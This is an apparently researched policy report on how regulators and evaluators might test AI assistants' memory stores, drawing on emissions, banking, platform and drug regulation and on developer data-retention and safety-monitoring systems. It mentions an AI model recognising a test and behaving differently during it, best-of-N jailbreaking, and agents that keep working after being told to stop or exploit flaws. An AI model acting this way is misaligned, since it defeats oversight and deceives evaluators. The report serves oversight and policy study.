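Removing the identifying details caused a second dispute. On 15 January, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them more lightly (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). Redaction would be a worse problem for a memory store. A copyright lawyer can compare an answer with a newspaper article without knowing who asked for it, but an assistant's behaviour may depend on the details that a redactor would remove, so heavy redaction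 might make the assistant behave differently. Each store also combines many facts about one person, which makes its owner easier to recognise than the author of a single chat.

In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before the company installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The parties were to discuss privacy protections for these logs in a confidential conference.

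The newspapers now say that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search, alleging that it had already built an internal database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). Brittain reported for Reuters in July that the newspapers had asked for sanctions and had also accused OpenAI of deleting billions of relevant conversations or making them unsearchable. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". If the newspapers are right, an evaluator should be careful about accepting a developer's word that a sample is too difficult to prepare. In early November the court had not yet ruled on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

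The order is a limited precedent for testing. OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit, and it based its objection on court rules and a general right to privacy without citing the Stored Communications Act. The newspapers' lawyers and consultants received transcripts, which they could read but not run as an assistant. In its statement, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, but said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order.

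### Three sets of secrets in one instance

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Three parties may have such secrets in a single test:

| Party | What it wants to protect | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, memory-selection software, safeguards | Contracts with testers and customers; Article 78 of the AI Act in official evaluations |
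| Customer | Training data, what the fine-tuned model has learned, business rules | Its contract with the developer; Article 78 in official evaluations |
| Evaluator | Test questions and scoring methods | Contracts; limits on the developer's logging under Regulation 2026/1755 in Commission evaluations |

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. This protects the insurer as well as OpenAI. The article also protects the conduct of inspections and audits, which gives evaluators a reason to keep their questions from both companies. Authorities can request only strictly necessary data, must store it securely and must delete it when they no longer need it.

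These duties restrict what happens to a secret after an official tester sees it, but they do not prevent the tester from seeing it. They apply to people carrying out the Act, so the rules for an embedded assessor working at OpenAI under a private contract depend on that contract.

Contracts can conflict when one transcript contains secrets of the insurer, OpenAI and the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator asks the insurer's model a secret question, and the model answers by quoting a claims letter, with the base model's reasoning attached. The insurer may object if OpenAI's safety staff read the letter, OpenAI may object if the insurer reads the reasoning, and the evaluator doesn't want either company to keep the question. A workable agreement would let the evaluator hold the full transcript and give each company a version without the others' secrets.

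The insurer's permission may also not be enough to begin testing. Developers' terms often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, and capability tests normally include such attempts. The evaluator would need written permission from OpenAI for the methods and from the insurer for the data.

### Testing one person's assistant

Suppose a woman in Dublin has a dot with a year of memories, some about her son's asthma and her former husband's drinking. An evaluator wants to run a copy of the dot 3,000 times to see whether it makes payments without her approval.

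If the Commission orders the test, it has to explain in its decision why it needs a real memory store rather than an invented one. It also needs a legal basis that covers the store, which Article 92 may not provide. The woman's asthma and drinking raise a separate problem, because neither Article 92 nor the regulation on access clearly authorises the use of health data. A court might find the public interest sufficient, but the Commission would be legally safer with her explicit consent and a copy from which OpenAI had removed facts about other people.

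A private evaluator such as METR would need the user's explicit consent from the start. METR and OpenAI would have to assess the privacy risks in advance, agree on who was responsible for what, and tell the user what they would keep and for how long. Because METR is in California, they would also need a lawful way to send the data there, probably standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission.

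OpenAI would still need to deal with her former husband's data. It could replace him with an invented person who has similar problems, which might change the dot's behaviour less than deleting him would. The evaluators could check the effect by having OpenAI run the dot with the original data and with the replacement, then report only the difference in how often it paid without approval.

The same test would be easier in Ohio. If the Stored Communications Act applies, the woman's consent would satisfy it, and federal law generally would not require her former husband's permission. HIPAA would cover the clinic's records of the son's asthma but not OpenAI's. OpenAI would still have to keep its privacy promises, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks them.

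If she refused, a private evaluator would have no right to the copy, even if OpenAI were willing to provide one and the law allowed it. A government tester would have to subpoena her or, if there were evidence of a crime, get a warrant. Her dot's past conversations might also come out in a lawsuit, but a lawyer who received them would have only a record of what the dot had done and could not test what it would do next.

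## How have regulators reached private systems in other industries?

A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over old conversations, but it does not give officials a routine way to test adapted instances. Regulators in some other industries have had similar routine access for decades. Emissions officials borrow people's cars, bank examiners read customers' loan files, and drug inspectors check patients' records.

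### Borrowing cars from their owners

Cars are the closest match to adapted AI instances because they also change with use after passing official tests. The US Clean Air Act requires cars to meet emission limits throughout their useful lives, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks that they do. The agency's powers apply to manufacturers, so it has to ask owners to lend their cars for testing.

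In the procedure EPA (2021) describes, a contractor takes names from Michigan's vehicle register and writes to 25 to 50 owners living within about 70 miles of the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor. The contractor then interviews willing owners by telephone about how they have used and maintained their cars. The first three suitable cars go to the laboratory, usually for two to four weeks. If any of them fails, the contractor recruits two more. Owners could choose $50 a day, or $20 a day and a loaner car. A more recent invitation from EPA (2024) offers $75 a day but no loaner.

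EPA staff run the tests. The manufacturer can attend, and it receives the results and helps find the cause of any failure. The contractor stores owners' names and payment records separately from the test results, which are public.

The programme is small. In the 2018 fiscal year, 993 contacts with owners led to 127 tests, at about $7,800 each. EPA now tests about 150 customers' cars a year, according to its *Private Vehicle Testing*. It chooses models partly at random and partly because of complaints, new technology or high sales. Fewer owners have been replying, and EPA thinks many mistake its letter for junk mail or a scam.

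A rule from EPA (1999) requires car manufacturers to run similar tests on customers' cars when the cars are about one and four years old, starting with 2001 models. Ford recruits volunteer owners by post.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

Neither of these programmes caught Volkswagen, as Yacobucci of the Congressional Research Service explained in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015). The evidence came from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that hired a team at West Virginia University after seeing reports that European diesel cars passed laboratory tests but polluted heavily on the road. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) show that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

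For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. The state's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory, using the standard driving cycle. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Result on the road |
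|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on a hilly rural route |

The report did not name the cars, but EPA later identified the two Volkswagens. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. None of the cars showed a fault code. The team warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

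Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and recalled cars to fix it, but new tests in California still found high emissions. The two regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test.

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software was in about 590,000 cars in the United States, with emissions up to 40 times the standard. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* reports that the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on one settlement and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software.

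Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly what the official emissions test looked like. An AI model that recognised a test could also behave differently during it. The West Virginia team avoided this problem by driving the cars normally, and it needed no help from Volkswagen.

### Europe's tests after Volkswagen

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) replaced the old rules for approving vehicles and lets the Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Since 2020, the national authority that approved a model has also had to test cars in use. According to the Swedish Transport Agency's *In-service conformity*, each authority checks at least 5% of a manufacturer's vehicle families every year, or at least two families, and publishes the results free of charge. Independent accredited laboratories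 may test as many families as they like.

Sweden tested 79 cars in 2025 and two failed, according to *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (Lindell, 2026). One emitted 61.9 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of 60. The other car's result was so extreme that the Swedish agency was still investigating it with Kia. In Britain, which has kept similar rules, all 21 cars tested passed, but the Vehicle Certification Agency's *In-Service Conformity (ISC) for Light Duty Emissions* reports trouble finding suitable cars.

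Neither country received any tests from independent laboratories that year. The law allows these tests, but apparently nobody wanted to pay for them. If AI evaluators gain a right to test adapted instances, they will also need money to run the tests.

### Online platforms: documents, data and live demonstrations

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can demand these platforms' data, enter their premises, copy records and require explanations of their algorithms. To monitor compliance, it can also order access to databases and appoint outside experts. The platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

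Researchers have their own right to a platform's public data. Those who pass a national regulator's vetting can also request internal data if they show they can keep it secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

The main case so far is the one the Commission opened against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. In January 2025, as EUbusiness reported, the Commission asked X for internal documents on the system that recommends posts, ordered it to preserve records of changes to its algorithms until the end of the year, and requested access to some of the interfaces that programs use to reach its content. A personal feed resembles an adapted instance, since it combines a shared ranking model with one user's history. But the Commission was examining the shared part, and it did not demand individual users' histories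 in any of these measures.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million. Of this, €40 million was for failures on researchers' access to data, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly and reviewed their applications badly. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its breaches and gave it six months to carry out the plan and then submit an audit. Researchers may therefore not get proper access until early 2027, more than three years after the case began.

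The Commission has had trouble both protecting confidential information and justifying secrecy. In January 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives published the Commission's reasons for fining X, with inconsistent redactions (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). A month later, the European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the Commission for presuming that platforms' reports on their own risks should stay secret.

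The DSA can also apply to an AI product inside a platform. In January 2026, the Commission began to investigate whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the AI assistant Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In such a case, the Commission does not have to decide whether users' data is part of a "model", which it might have to do under the AI Act.

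Britain's Online Safety Act gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, a power that suits software better. Ofcom can require a company to run a test or demonstration and let officials watch it remotely in real time. Ofcom decides what it needs to see, the company operates its own system, and the data can stay where it is. For example, Ofcom could have a company send the same requests to an assistant with and without its stored memory. It can also appoint an expert to write a report at the company's expense.

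Ofcom has faced much simpler refusals. In October 2025 it fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. By then 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that the British regulator had no authority over it.

### Banks: examiners on site and power over suppliers

American bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs, and the law generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months. At the largest banks, teams of resident examiners work all year. Examiners read loan files that contain customers' private financial information, and customers cannot object. The Right to Financial Privacy Act, which restricts the government's access to bank records, exempts supervisors' examinations but limits what supervisors can pass to other agencies. Examination reports belong to the regulator, and a bank may not publish them.

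Even resident examiners can miss a serious problem. Employees at Wells Fargo opened roughly two million accounts that customers may not have authorised, mostly to meet sales targets. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had examiners on site. In a 2017 review of its own work, the OCC found that these examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives and had not followed up properly. The *Los Angeles Times* made the problem public in 2013. In 2016, the OCC, the federal consumer finance regulator and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties totalling $185 million. In 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its controls, and kept this limit in place for seven years.

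A regulator can also use outside experts. Britain's financial regulators can order a firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person", often from an accounting or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either chooses the expert or approves the firm's choice. This would suit the European Commission's AI Office, which has few technical staff. But such experts often depend on the same industry for the rest of their work.

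Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, US regulators can examine work that a bank sends to a supplier as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. In April 2019, Federal Reserve examiners used this power to visit an Amazon facility in Virginia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon let them read some documents only on Amazon's laptops and take nothing away. METR, which had no statutory power, also worked on its developer's laptops when it tested OpenAI's systems in 2026, so legal authority had not made the examiners' working conditions much better.

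Three months after that visit, Capital One disclosed that a hacker had taken data about roughly 100 million Americans from the bank's storage on Amazon's cloud. The OCC fined Capital One $80 million. It did not fine Amazon, because the bank remained responsible for work it had outsourced.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives financial supervisors direct powers over financial firms' technology suppliers. A bank's contract for a critical function must let both the bank and its supervisors inspect the supplier. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they can now inspect all 19 directly. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on this first list.

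DORA also requires the most important financial firms to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years on the live systems that support their critical functions. The firm normally hires outside testers, and the authority approves the scope of the test. If the bank in Case C used its agent for a critical function, the test could include the agent with its real memory store. But the testers would be looking for ways to break in and might never learn whether the agent made payments without approval.

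### Medicines: inspecting the maker's own tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter a drug or device factory at reasonable times, take samples and copy records. Companies run most of the tests themselves, and inspectors check whether the records match what happened. If a company refuses to let the FDA inspect a factory, it can no longer legally sell the drugs made there.

Since 2012, the FDA has been able to demand a drug maker's records before an inspection or instead of one, and in 2022 Congress extended this power to medical devices. The agency relied heavily on remote assessments when the pandemic stopped travel. A company must supply the records, but it can decline a live video tour.

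Clinical trials are the most useful precedent for private data. FDA inspectors can read and copy doctors' records of patients in a trial. The doctor does not have to reveal patients' names unless a case needs closer study or the inspectors have reason to suspect the records are false. The consent form must mention that the FDA may inspect patients' records, so patients know this beforehand.

Inspecting records works only if they are accurate. The Indian drug maker Ranbaxy reported false dates for tests of how well its medicines kept. It had run some tests weeks or months late, and others within days of each other instead of months apart. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, alerted the authorities. The FDA blocked imports of about 30 of the company's medicines in 2008, and in 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty and the company agreed to pay $500 million. An AI developer could similarly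 falsify test logs, and an inspector who saw only the logs might not notice.

### What carries over to adapted instances

Privacy is the main difference between testing a car and testing an assistant. Owners can take their belongings out of a car before lending it without changing its emissions, but the woman in Dublin can't remove her private information from her dot without changing what is being tested. EPA can also publish results for each car because exhaust readings reveal little about the owner. OpenAI could copy the woman's dot so that she wouldn't have to give it up for weeks, but the tester might still have the copy after the test.

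EPA's sample sizes wouldn't suit adapted AI systems either. If three randomly chosen cars of one model pass, the upper 95% confidence limit on that model's failure rate is still about 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63). EPA accepts such small samples because it relies on engineering judgement and because cars of one model leave the factory nearly identical. Memory stores differ from the start, so a sample of three would reveal very little.

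The rules on clinical trial records could carry over more easily. A law could let testers examine instances under code numbers and learn an owner's name only if they suspected false records, and developers could tell users about this when they sign up. But a typical trial record contains much less about other people than a memory store does.

Regulators have the strongest powers over companies that need a licence or other approval from them. Volkswagen explained its software after regulators withheld the certificates it needed to sell next year's cars, and Wells Fargo had to accept a limit on its growth because it needed the Federal Reserve's approval to operate as it did. AI developers need no comparable licence in the United States. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market as a last resort, but developers don't need a certificate for each new model.

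Regulators can also use licences to reach private owners. Many American states require regular emissions tests before an owner can renew a car's registration. Nobody has to register an assistant, so the home user in Case D has no permit that a regulator could withhold.

### Did these powers need decades and a scandal?

Sceptics can object that regulators gained these powers slowly, and usually after people had been harmed. In 1938, Congress gave the FDA authority to inspect factories after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. European authorities began compulsory tests of cars in use more than four years after Volkswagen's admission. If AI follows the same pattern, outside testers will get access to adapted instances only after those instances have done serious damage.

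Arguably, scandals often speed up reforms that officials already want. European Accreditation, an association of the bodies that certify laboratories, notes that the European Commission had identified the need to act on non-compliant vehicles before the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in September 2015. The EU gave the Commission power to evaluate AI models without waiting for a disaster.

Some supervisors can also act under existing law. Bank examiners can ask how the agent in Case C uses its memory, and the FDA can inspect a company that builds an adapted model into a medical device. These powers cover only regulated firms, so they would not help with a personal dot.

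Speed is a harder problem, even where the law exists. The case against X will have taken about three years to produce proper access for researchers. OpenAI released three versions of ChatGPT's memory in just over two years, so an investigation at that pace could end with an order about a system that no longer exists.

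## What if the developer cannot see the customer's data either?

Bank examiners can read loan files because banks keep them. But many businesses use AI models on terms that stop the developer from keeping their data, or from reading it without the customer's help. An outside evaluator may then get nothing useful from the developer, even if the developer wants to cooperate or a regulator orders it to. Businesses rely on three protections: zero data retention (ZDR), separation between customers, and encryption keys that the customer controls.

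### What zero data retention covers

By default, OpenAI logs the text that passes through its API and keeps it for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which OpenAI must approve for each customer, keeps the customer's text out of those logs and overrides any setting that would store a response. A less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps text out of the logs but leaves the storage features working.

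ZDR does not cover every feature, which is why the bank in Case C stores its agent's memory itself. The terms that OpenAI currently publishes let it hold the following for a ZDR customer:

| Feature | What OpenAI may still hold |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and responses | No lasting record, but an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, and the results of background jobs for about ten minutes |
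| Audio responses | A copy for one hour |
| Stored conversations, files, vector stores and fine-tuning jobs | Everything, until the customer deletes it |
| Images that may show child sexual abuse | The image, so that a person can review it |

Suppose the insurer in Case B also runs a claims agent under ZDR and keeps the agent's memory in its own database, as the bank in Case C does. OpenAI could give an investigator the training letters and run the fine-tuned model, but it would not have anything the agent had since saved about claimants.

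OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. Under Private Retention, it then keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs that its staff cannot read unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, it may keep the text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A regulator worried about one company's agent could ask OpenAI to use Safety Retention, but the records would not cover the agent's earlier use.

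### Separate storage and customer-held keys

Tenant isolation separates one customer's data from another's on shared infrastructure. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud also offers OpenAI's models, stores files and conversations in the customer's own section of Azure, in the same region as the rest of the service, and encrypts them. OpenAI similarly gives each dot a protected workspace.

Isolation keeps customers out of each other's data but doesn't keep out the company that runs the machines, so OpenAI could still copy a dot for a tester. Isolation makes sampling slower, because a tester comparing 299 businesses' agents might have to arrange entry to a separate area for each one.

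Customer-managed keys also restrict the developer. OpenAI's version, Enterprise Key Management, works in four steps:

1. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the customer's text with it.
2. OpenAI sends the data key to a key service that the customer controls, usually in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The service encrypts the data key with a master key that OpenAI never receives.
3. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted text.
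4. To read the text, OpenAI asks the customer's key service to decrypt the data key, then keeps the decrypted key in memory for a short time.

OpenAI can therefore read the text for as long as the customer's key service allows it to decrypt the text. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, if the customer withdraws permission, OpenAI normally loses access within an hour. If the customer revokes the key permanently, nobody can recover the data, including the customer. A bank could stop a test by permanently revoking its key, but it would lose everything in that workspace.

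The customer might also notice a test. Anthropic, which offers a similar scheme, says that the customer's cloud logs record every operation Anthropic performs with the key. But the logs may not show which documents the developer read. At OpenAI, one data key can cover many messages, and the number of requests to the key service does not match the number of messages.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The main dispute of 2026 began when Anthropic decided that ZDR was too risky for its most capable models. From 9 June, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. The rule applied on every platform, including other companies' clouds. It changed nothing for ordinary consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept.

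Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes one gets through. Checking each request in isolation might miss the pattern. Anthropic's staff could not read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open it in certain cases, such as when automated systems had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

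Customers with ZDR had to give it up to use the new models. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks a request if the model requires retention and the customer's account is set to retain no data. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had signalled the rule was a new normal, not a one-time exception. Three days after the rule took effect, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models for all users, citing a US export control directive, but the argument about retention continued.

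Many companies were angry. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who works closely with Anthropic describing an "almost allergic reaction". Some executives feared that their trade secrets would end up helping competitors, although OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they do not train on business customers' data without permission. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

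The rule also deterred an outside evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions. Evaluators who want access to other people's records therefore have good reasons to want zero data retention for their own.

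According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks". The following week, OpenAI announced a system that it said could find such attacks without showing customers' text to its staff.

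### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to the consulting firm behind Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Convective's summary of the implementation guide and OpenAI's post together give these steps:

1. OpenAI's software checks each exchange separately, as it already does under ZDR.
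2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The customer must leave them there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the location, but no copy.
3. Automated systems analyse related exchanges together. They search for patterns such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, or an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.
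4. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity without any of the text. It can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert.
5. The customer's staff investigate. They can send material to OpenAI if they want to appeal or help with an investigation.

OpenAI's staff do not get the text even when the system flags it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because US law requires it to report such material. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the records itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Convective explains that OpenAI would then hold the data but be unable to read it.

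The promise that the developer cannot see the customer's data applies to people, not software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a program has to decrypt the text to analyse it, wherever the customer stores it. If the customer manages the keys, its key service has to take part in each decryption.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic relented soon afterwards. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, EFS, that the company designed with more than 100 companies, including large banks. Eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 while they waited for EFS.

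EFS keeps the 30 days of records but moves them to the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as the use of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer's staff review whatever the systems flag. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so Anthropic's staff might still read flagged text from a customer that accepted the default review.

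EFS reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Its alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses. Customers can collect them from their storage or feed them into their security software. Anthropic intends the system to catch both people who misuse agents and agents that exceed their users' intentions, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

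On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers have zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, but it does not share retained text with the models' developers. If the bank in Case C used Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic might know almost nothing about what the agent had done.

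### What would an order to the developer produce?

If a developer never stored the text, an order for past records produces nothing, but a court can order the developer to start keeping data. In the New York Times case, OpenAI had to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, because it had never stored their data.

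With customer-managed keys, OpenAI can technically decrypt what it stores for the bank while the bank's key service still works, and a regulator could argue that it must. The bank could withdraw permission within the hour, although doing so after learning of an investigation might be illegal destruction of evidence.

A developer with Private Safety Processing also has a useful record of alerts. OpenAI, for example, could tell a regulator that one company's agent had set off a dozen severe alerts in a month. This would help find the rare dangerous instances that a random sample misses, without anybody reading a private message. The alerts would be a poor guide to everyday misbehaviour, such as unapproved invoices, because the system searches for serious misuse.

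To get the text itself, the evaluator has to ask the customer or get an order against the customer. Both new systems make this more worthwhile than it was under plain ZDR, because the customer now has records that it might not otherwise have kept. In Case C the bank's software adds relevant memories to each prompt, so a stored prompt shows which memories the agent had when it acted. This is valuable evidence after an incident if the investigator gets to it within 30 days. But under OpenAI's system the records cover only the exchanges that the classifiers or the sampling rule picked out, so the decisive exchange may be missing.

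It is less clear whether someone suing the developer could also obtain these records. Neither company had addressed that question by early September, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

### Could an auditor use the same channel?

Both systems let software analyse private text and send out a short result but not the text itself. The companies built them to detect misuse, but an outside evaluator could in theory use the same channel to ask a different question. This is an inference from the two designs.

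The simplest test would count events. The auditor would supply a classifier that recognises payments made without approval, and the channel would return only the total. Suppose the bank's agent makes 10,000 payments in a month, 10 of them unapproved. If the classifier catches 80% of the unapproved payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will report about 58 cases, of which 50 are false alarms. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. With q as the flagged share of payments, s as the share of real cases caught and f as the false-alarm rate, the true rate is

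p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here the formula gives (0.0058 − 0.005) / (0.8 − 0.005), or about one in a thousand, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate were really 0.4% and the auditor still assumed 0.5%, the result would be negative. For rare events, somebody has to check the flagged payments by hand, and only the bank's staff can read them.

Software could also use the records to run a small experiment. It would send the model each stored prompt twice, once with the bank's saved memories and once without, and report only the difference in how often the model tried to pay without asking. Over a few thousand prompts, this would measure memory's effect on the agent, much as Shao and colleagues did with their coding agent. The experiment would need imitation payment tools and the same version of the base model. It would test one step at a time, so it could miss problems that build up over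 a long task. Under OpenAI's system, the auditor would have to use only the randomly sampled exchanges, because the flagged ones would make the agent look worse than it is.

The bank would have to agree to this, since it accepted the channel for detecting misuse. An auditor who could ask unlimited questions could also work out private facts from the counts, for example by asking for the total for payments to one clinic in one week. The agreement would have to limit the number of questions and rule out any that concerned only a few people.

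The auditor would also have to trust whoever runs the software. In an interview for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research considers the architecture of OpenAI's system feasible but thinks verifying it is the hard part. Neither company had published an independent audit by early September. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, suggests in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that remote attestation, a hardware-signed proof of which code is running, could give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems.

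The assessors now working at OpenAI could take a first step without any customer's data. OpenAI includes safeguards and monitoring systems in the scope of their work. They could invent records in which they know what the agent did, run them through the channel, and measure how many cases it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

### Are these protections worth their cost to oversight?

Customers have strong reasons for wanting these protections. A law firm may have no right to show a client's privileged papers to a developer's staff, and a drug company has to control who reads its safety reports. If the developer never keeps the records, thieves cannot steal them from it. The protections also cover people who have no say in the arrangement, such as a bank's own customers.

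Refusing to serve customers who keep their data from the developer could make oversight harder. Forlini reports that companies worried about their data are turning to open-weight models they can run themselves. A bank that did this would move from Case C to something like Case D, where no developer checks for misuse. A developer that receives only a category and a severity score still knows more than one that has lost the customer.

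The biggest drawback arises when the customer is the problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now provide the staff to handle alerts. A large bank can afford that, but a small firm may leave alerts unread. Managers who profit from what an agent is doing have a reason to ignore them. Wells Fargo, which helped to design Anthropic's system, once failed for years to stop its employees from opening unauthorised accounts. OpenAI's design is somewhat better here, because OpenAI receives a signal that lets it act against an account even if the customer does nothing.

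Patterns that span several customers may also be harder to find. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in a September Anthropic report, that targeted about 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If each victim's records are in its own storage, nobody can compare them directly, and the developer has to notice the connection from the alerts.

For large regulated companies the exchange seems reasonable, provided that an outsider tests the monitoring and a supervisor can order the customer to open its records. Private individuals do not have the same options. Axios notes that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and OpenAI limits customer-managed keys in ChatGPT to Enterprise and Edu workspaces. The woman in Dublin therefore cannot keep her dot's memory out of OpenAI's reach the way a bank can with its own data. If OpenAI refuses to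 show that memory to a tester, the reason will be law or company policy.

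## Who can produce state kept by other firms or on users' own devices?

In Case D, the agent runs on its owner's computer. Its memory is either in a folder there or on the servers of a company that sells memory as a service. The model's developer may not know this company exists, so even a fully cooperative developer could give a tester only a model with no history.

### How outside memory services work

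Mem0 is software that sits between an application and its language model. After a conversation, the application sends the messages to Mem0, which uses a language model to pick out facts worth keeping. For example, "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats". Mem0 drops facts it already has, saves the text of each new one in a database and adds it to a searchable vector store. Before the next request to the model, the application searches the store, and Mem0 ranks the facts by meaning, exact words and names. The application then decides which facts to put in the prompt.

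By default, Mem0 does not keep the original conversation, so a tester who obtains the store can't check its facts against what the user said. The stored facts can also depend on the software version. In the design described in *Mem0* (2025), a model compared each new fact with similar old ones and could rewrite or delete the old ones. Mem0's automatic process now only adds facts, so if someone moves from Austin to Seattle, the store may keep both cities until the application removes one.

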